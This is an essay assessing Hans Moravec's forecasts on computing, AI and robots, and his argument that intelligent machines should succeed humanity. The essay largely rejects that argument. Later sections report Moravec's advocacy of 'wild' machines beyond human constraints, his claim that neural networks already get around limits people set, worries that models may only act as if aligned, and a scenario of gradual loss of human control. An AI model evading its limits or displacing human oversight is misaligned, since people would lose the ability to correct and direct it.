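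A bigger difficulty is that Moravec counted instructions, while makers of graphics cards count floating-point operations, which are single sums or multiplications on numbers with a fractional part. Many instructions do no arithmetic and instead fetch a number from memory, compare two values or jump to another part of the program. But one instruction on a modern processor can perform 32 floating-point operations. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when thousands of arithmetic units do the same thing to different data without waiting for memory. The count also depends on precision. For the very short numbers that neural networks can use, Nvidia advertises more than 3,000 trillion operations a second for the same RTX 5090, thirty times the standard figure.

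No single conversion between the two units holds for all programs. The substitution is fairer than it might seem for Moravec's purposes, because he based his estimate on detecting edges and motion in an image, which repeats the same few steps for every region. Graphics cards do this kind of work very well. But in his 1998 paper on computer hardware and the brain, Moravec put the brain's memory at about 100 million megabytes, some 3,000 times the RTX 5090's built-in 32,000 megabytes.

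The trend has held up too. Moravec noted in 2004 that Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about six million dollars, into a machine that performed over 10 trillion operations a second. That is about $600,000 per trillion, against $19 for the RTX 5090 at its list price. The price halved fifteen times in twenty-one years, or once every seventeen months. This somewhat overstates the card's advantage, since the Virginia Tech figure came from a benchmark that used longer numbers. Moravec's date for human-level robots needed only a doubling every two years.

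### What *Mind Children* predicted

People still argue about whether Moravec's first book forecast human-level AI or only the hardware for it. In a December 2021 essay, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Moravec had predicted human-level AI by 2010. The wiki page *Hans Moravec* repeats this claim. Yudkowsky cited the prediction to warn against forecasting when AI will arrive by comparing computers with brains. If he read the book correctly, that method had already produced one wrong forecast.

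Moravec's defenders point to the book's forecast that, if progress continued at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would match the brain's 10 trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The forecast was too cautious about hardware. The Virginia Tech machine reached that speed about six years before the first date, and a $700 graphics card reached it in 2017. Gwern calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate".

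The defenders are right about 2010, but the book made forecasts about more than hardware. One of its headings places human equivalence 40 years away, in 2028, and Moravec described the robot that would work beside people in half a century, or about 2038. He plainly expected the software to follow soon after the computers. The fairest reading is that he dated cheap human-level hardware to about 2030 and human-level machines to roughly the same decade. *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995) gives Moravec's date for human-level robots as 2040, so he had settled on that forecast several years before the Stanford symposium.

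### Reasoning came first

Moravec forecast four generations of robots, which would first follow fixed routines, then learn, then model the world, and finally reason abstractly. Language models, which learn by predicting text, reached the fourth stage without going through the other three.

The clearest measurements come from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds how long a task can take them before a model's success rate falls to half. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours for public models, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

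Cheaper hardware explains only a little of this. Computing power that doubles every eighteen months grows by about 15% in 3.6 months, the time in which the tasks doubled in length. Companies have also spent far more on computing and found better ways to train models. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, and the language model GPT-5.5 Pro drafted a question for Gwern's list about whether the computation needed for training is the better comparison. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A machine with Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years for that. He had proposed that factory computers a thousand times more powerful should do the robots' learning, but even one of those would need about six years.

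The models lead in reasoning, but in METR's tests they did worse on tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The reversal shows most clearly in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models at 522 tasks that call for intuitive judgments about pictures. It attributed 53% of the failures to perception, 41% to inferring what a picture does not show, such as a hidden object, an earlier event or a person's motive, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Moravec expected his third generation of robots to make such inferences using a model of the world. These systems have many of the abilities he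 assigned to the fourth generation but are still weak in some he assigned to the second and third.

Those percentages describe the kinds of error, not how often models make them. A second benchmark, *HumanSightBench* (2026), has 2,876 questions on skills such as counting and following a moving object. Its designers set out to establish, without relying on model results, that people find the questions easy. The models they then tested showed consistent weaknesses.

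In *Mind Children*, Moravec himself observed that it is much easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He also expected that the robot of about 2038 would reason "astonishingly better" than a person but have roughly human perception and mobility. That forecast is closer to the present state of AI than the sequence he proposed a decade later, in which robots had to develop every lower ability before they could reason like humans.

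However, the paradox is an unreliable guide to what comes next. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested it empirically and that it predicts less than its fame suggests. Language is a problem for the paradox. Talking is easy for people and was very hard for computers for decades, but it quite suddenly stopped being hard for computers.

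### How the Go example ended

At Stanford, John Holland had used Go to show that faster computers would not be enough. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. *How frightened should we be of AI* (2018) describes a move by AlphaGo so unexpected that Lee left the room. The move proved decisive about fifty exchanges later.

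Holland was right that speed alone would not be enough, and AlphaGo avoided most of the search that had made Go so hard for computers. One neural network, trained on games between strong players, picked out the few moves worth considering. Another estimated who was winning, so the program did not have to play each line to the end. Researchers had already published all the main components, and DeepMind's achievement was to combine them and train them on a large scale.

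A later version, AlphaGo Zero (2017), shows the value of method more clearly. It learned only by playing against itself, and it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee, using 4 specialised chips to that version's 48. According to Fortune (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience that year that the program pulled far ahead of human experts once it began generating its own training data. But generating that data took millions of games, which no computer in 2000 could have played in a reasonable time.

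AlphaGo needed both new methods and more computing, so neither man's account fits completely. Holland had called for strong theory, but DeepMind succeeded without a theory of Go or of intelligence. Moravec had expected skill to follow from computing power without great insights. The insights behind AlphaGo were modest compared with what Holland thought necessary, but the extra power would have achieved very little without them.

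### Moravec's own verdict

In the 2026 interview, Moravec said AI was broadly on the course he had predicted and would not take much longer. He named one serious mistake, which was expecting advanced AI to consist of modules that people designed for particular abilities, with rules about what the machine was allowed to do. According to Huxiu, he had not foreseen that neural networks would learn their abilities from data with so little human direction, or that they would so soon converse well enough to pass for a person.

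Moravec had been well placed to foresee this. Hinton was developing neural networks on the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take them seriously. He thought they copied the outward form of a brain that nobody understood, in the hope of reproducing its behaviour. Critics had said much the same about his own plan to reach intelligence by adding computing power. His own evidence also contained a hint, since he had reported that programs for reading print began to learn typefaces from examples once computers were fast enough.

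Moravec's forecasts for computing power can fairly be called "on course", as can those for reasoning, allowing for the reversed order. His forecasts for robots, which he had worked on all his life and given the most dates for, were not on course. His mistake about software also undermined his assumption that people would write the machines' motives themselves, on which he had partly based his hopes for the mind children.

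## Whether robots should succeed humanity

At the end of *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, which he published eight months after the symposium, Moravec argued that people would keep developing intelligent machines because each step would make somebody richer. The robots would do essential work better and more cheaply than humans, and could "rather quickly" displace humans from existence. This alarmed Moravec less than it did many others, because he regarded the machines as humanity's progeny, or mind children, and as "ourselves in more potent form". He thought they offered humanity its best chance of a long-term future, so people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

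Moravec thought people could arrange a comfortable retirement first. They could create "tame" superintelligences and induce them to protect and support humans "for a while", much as grown children sometimes look after elderly parents. This would take advance planning and diligent upkeep. But he believed the future belonged to "wild" intelligences, beyond human constraints, and he admitted that nobody had adequate tools for predicting what they would do.

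Moravec made three claims: machines will succeed people, nobody can prevent it, and it would be good. His certainty varied. He called the development of intelligent machines "a near-term inevitability" but wrote only that they *could* displace people. Yet he said without qualification that the future would belong to the wild ones. The claim that this would be good also needs its own argument, since few people conclude that ageing is good because it has so far been inevitable.

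Moravec had held this view for years. In *Mind Children*, in a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he described a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Platt's 1995 profile describes both stages of the retirement plan. First, laws would require robot companies to serve people, and writing those laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does", according to the excerpt kept by Elon University, which archives old predictions about technology. Later, the machines would become "superintelligent wildlife", according to another excerpt there, and convert all the local materials into more machines. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and the mathematician Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in an essay on Moravec's ideas, as Elon University records.

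### Could anyone stop it?

Joy did not dispute Moravec's forecast. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as those of 2000, enough for the machines Moravec described. In his *Wired* essay he quoted at length a passage from *Robot* that he called "a textbook dystopia". In it Moravec wrote that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. When the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern mammals eliminated almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought governments could tax the robots' output and support people on it, perhaps for a long while.

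Joy worried most about self-replication, because a robot or an engineered microbe that copies itself can become many, while a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected individuals to be able to build the new weapons from knowledge alone. He therefore proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and the 1972 international convention that followed. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct and report violations. He admitted that this would require verification on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy.

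Moravec spoke next at Stanford and put the chance of stopping these technologies at "essentially zero". According to the transcript at organism.earth, he agreed with Joy that people can develop them on a small scale without special materials. He added that competition rewards every small improvement, because a company that makes a process slightly better grows at another's expense. He recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the late 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were overtaking American ones. By one listener's account, Merkle sided with Moravec, Kurzweil gave them some support, and Koza sided with Joy.

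Competition explains why no company would stop alone, but governments acting together might still be able to stop all of them, as Joy wanted. Human cloning is some evidence that they could. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and three decades later nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. But there is little money in cloning people, while almost any employer could make money from a good robot. Joy's own example, biological weapons, is also less encouraging than he thought. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them and then secretly expanded its programme, as Russia admitted in 1992, and the convention has never had an inspectorate.

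Advanced AI has proved easier to monitor than either man expected. Training a leading model takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and few companies can make the chips or afford the data centre. Inspectors could count the chips and data centres, as they count uranium centrifuges. Monitoring may not stay this easy. If the price of computing keeps halving every seventeen months, as it has since 2004, it will fall a thousandfold in about fourteen years. Anyone who obtains a trained model can also copy it.

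Some developers now call for restraint. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate to "pace" the most advanced AI (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Calling for restraint is easy, so this is weak evidence that anyone will slow down. It does suggest that "essentially zero" was too confident, since only agreement among competitors could change the incentives Moravec described.

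### Dynamite and immune systems

Moravec also said that societies adapt to new weapons. He argued that dynamite in a sense reproduces itself, because people pass on the knowledge of how to make it, and that anybody can build a fertiliser bomb. In his account, this has led to isolated attacks, and societies have developed ways to counter them, just as immune systems evolved after organisms began to eat one another. He said that an engineered disease might do considerable damage if somebody released it, but that a thousand times as many people would then work to stop it as had created it.

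The comparison with immune systems leaves out how they evolved. Countless organisms died while these defences developed, but others survived. Humanity is a single population and has to survive the first attack to learn from it. The COVID-19 pandemic partly supports Moravec. Scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a tested vaccine less than eleven months later, but the disease killed millions in the meantime. A virus that spread as fast and killed half the people it infected would have done most of its damage before the vaccine existed, and it might have killed the people who make vaccines.

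The severity of the worst possible attack therefore matters more than the number of attacks. If a million people have the means to attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, there will be about one attack a year. People can learn from these attacks if all of them are survivable, as they did with dynamite. But if each attack has a 1% chance of ending civilisation and defences never improve, civilisation has only a 50% chance of lasting 69 years.

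Merkle asked whether a given technology favours attack or defence, which is more useful than asking whether defences will appear. A bomb damages one place, and an attacker who wants to hit another needs another bomb. With a self-replicating weapon, the attacker has to build only one, while the defender has to protect everybody. Merkle offered a safeguard for nanotechnology called the "broadcast architecture", in which tiny machines carry no full set of instructions and wait for signals from outside, so a machine that escaped could not keep copying itself. This is a sensible precaution against accidents, but somebody who wanted a weapon would leave it out.

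In his essay, Joy had already used the same comparison to an immune system to reject defensive shields. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had proposed an artificial immune system for the biosphere, and Joy pointed out that immune systems sometimes attack the body they are supposed to protect.

Moravec's last resort was that "robotics can evade both" biotechnology and nanotechnology, because people who had copied their minds into computers could not catch a disease. This is an odd reply to Joy, because it protects humans by turning them into machines, and Joy doubted that the result would be human. The immune system is also the wrong comparison for succession itself, because the marsupials in Moravec's example from Panama lost out to animals that were slightly better at making a living, not to an attack.

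### Would robots take humanity's place?

Kelly doubted that competition would end with robots replacing humans, because replacement is rare in nature. He argued that most new species find new niches instead of driving old species out of theirs, and that most extinctions have other causes, such as a changing climate or a comet. He expected artificial minds to be more like aliens than like artificial humans. He pointed out that a pocket calculator was already better at arithmetic than anyone in the hall, and nobody felt threatened by it.

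Moravec's example partly supports Kelly. South America's large pouched predators seem to have been declining before the northern cats and dogs arrived, and more than a hundred species of opossum live in the Americas today. But a universal robot is hard to confine to a niche because it is meant to do almost any chore. One species can also destroy another without adopting its way of life, as people have done to many animals by clearing the land they lived on.

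Moravec's argument in *Robot* was about prices. If a robot can do a job for $1 an hour, for example, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same job. If food and housing cost the person $3 for every hour worked, they cannot live on wages, however many new jobs appear, unless customers insist on a human for those jobs. The person could still live on a share of the robots' profits or on tax-funded payments. Survival would then depend on who owns the robots and who controls the government, and Kelly's niches would not determine either.

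Moravec's tame machines are an arrangement of this kind, and he did not expect it to last. He even thought it could end violently. Huxiu describes a version in which robots leave for space, evolve there, and return to destroy what remains of their biological ancestors. Moravec did not hope for this, but it does not seem to have troubled him much.

### What makes an heir

In 1995 Moravec denied that succession would be humanity's demise. In a passage kept by Elon University, he said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more make people extinct than a new generation of children does its parents. But the deaths of parents are not an extinction because their children are human and can have human children of their own. Parents also die of age or illness, not because their children have become more capable. It would be monstrous to tell a pensioner to bow out because he can no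 longer contribute, and it is not obvious why the same advice becomes wise when it is given to everyone.

His better argument is about survival. At Stanford he quoted the space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who called Earth the cradle of mankind and said that people cannot live in the cradle forever. Machines could survive in places that would kill a human, and could preserve something of humanity after a disaster on Earth. That is a good reason to build machines that can survive in space, but it doesn't give people a reason to leave Earth to them.

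Whether the machines would carry on humanity depends on what they inherit. They would have no human genes, but adopted children don't have their parents' genes either and are still their heirs. Moravec thought culture could replace genes as the inheritance that matters. Knowledge alone seems too little, though. Few parents would recognise a machine as their child if it had read every library but cared about nothing in them, however much knowledge it preserved.

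Kelly liked the comparison of robots to children and drew advice from it. He thought people should teach robots values that will make them good citizens, as parents prepare a child for independence, and then let go and accept some worry. This suits Moravec's tame machines, which people would shape for human purposes. It is much less clear that the values would survive in his wild machines after many generations of competition with nobody to correct them. Moravec expected the future to belong to the wild machines, which have the weaker claim to be humanity's children. Joy thought that even machines that began as copies of human minds would "in no sense be our children".

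Whether robots should succeed humanity also depends on whether they would be conscious. If they had no experiences, their civilisation could fill the galaxy without being good for anybody in it. Hofstadter had not wanted to spend the afternoon on consciousness, which was reasonable for a discussion of what machines would be able to do. According to one listener's notes, Moravec suggested that consciousness may be an interpretation of a pattern, so someone who knew what to look for could perhaps find it even in rocks.

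The philosopher Hilary Putnam had raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that a rock can in effect count as running any program. He paired the rock's physical states over ten seconds, in order, with the program's steps. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a computer running a program would also have responded correctly to different input, and that the pairing doesn't guarantee this for the rock. If Moravec meant that any pattern is enough for consciousness, then consciousness gives no reason to prefer robots to rocks as humanity's successors. If he would have accepted a restriction like Chalmers's, a robot might well qualify, but people would need to understand how it works before letting it succeed them.

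### Who is "we"?

Moravec wrote that it behoves "us" to bow out, but he could speak only for himself. A person may decide to have no children, or may one day choose uploading, without taking anything from a neighbour who wants to go on living and have human grandchildren. Succession would take that future from the neighbour, and even a large majority in favour could not consent on behalf of those who refused.

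Weizenbaum made this objection in harsher words. Moravec recalled in his 2026 interview that when the two debated in Germany, Weizenbaum said they were basically discussing the genocide of biological humans. According to Huxiu, Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever. This is true, but every person dies too, and nobody accepts that as a defence to murder. It also doesn't establish when humans will die out. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, and *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old.

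Gwern, who drew up questions for Moravec before the interview, wanted to make him choose between a future in which humans survive without AI and one in which AI replaces them and spreads across the galaxy. Moravec's judgment holds only if the second is better. Most people would first want to know why humans and AI could not both survive, as Kelly expected them to.

Hofstadter rephrased the symposium's question as "Who will be 'we' in '93?", allowing that "we" might one day include machines, but the prospect made him uneasy. In the 1990s he had heard pieces in the style of Chopin written by the composer David Cope's program, and he was dismayed that something so simple could imitate music he had thought expressed a soul. He still thought machines of real depth were far off. In 2007 he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell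 the good from the bad.

By 2023 Hofstadter had lost that confidence, as the title of the forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* suggests. He said that the human race might soon be eclipsed and that he thought about it every day. He pointed out that artificial brains do not have to fit inside a skull, and that they were improving at an astounding rate while human intelligence was not. He feared they would become as incomprehensible to people as people are to cockroaches. Moravec had expected a gap like this and was proud of it, as a parent might be of a brilliant child, though such a parent usually understands at least some of what the child is doing.

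### Neural networks and the retirement plan

Moravec pictured a gentle succession when he believed that people would write AI as software and decide every nuance of its motives. In 2026 he said that neural networks do not allow this kind of control, and that the networks were already getting around the limits people set. According to Huxiu, he concluded that people will have to make way for them anyway.

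But this removes the part of his plan that provided for people. In the 2000 version, tame machines would support humans in retirement while humanity faded away. If nobody can keep the machines tame, there may be no retirement, and one would expect a supporter of the plan to ask whether to slow down. Moravec did not, because he regards succession as a natural change of generations. But being natural is not enough reason to accept it, since smallpox was also natural and people eradicated it.

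He also exaggerates the consequences of losing hand-written code. Parents influence a child's motives without coding them. Companies shape language models with examples, feedback and written principles, which is closer to Kelly's advice than to the modules Moravec had in mind. Models that learn from human writing also take in far more human culture than his programmed robots would have. However, children are born with an evolved capacity for attachment and sympathy, and nobody can yet reliably check whether a model has adopted its trainers' intended values or has only learned to behave as if it had.

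Some powerful people now talk about succession much as Moravec did. In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. A single social media post is weak evidence of a considered view, but this one is hard to read as a plan for keeping people in charge.

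People could also lose control without dying out. If they let wiser machines decide for them, they would be living in Moravec's comfortable retirement, and they might enter it without ever choosing to. Joy had quoted a passage about this by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's crimes appalled Joy, but he could not dismiss the reasoning. In Kaczynski's scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the system is so complex that switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. A parliament could keep all its formal powers throughout, but to use them it would need people who can still judge the machines' decisions and manage without them. Employers have little reason to pay for such people while the machines are working well.
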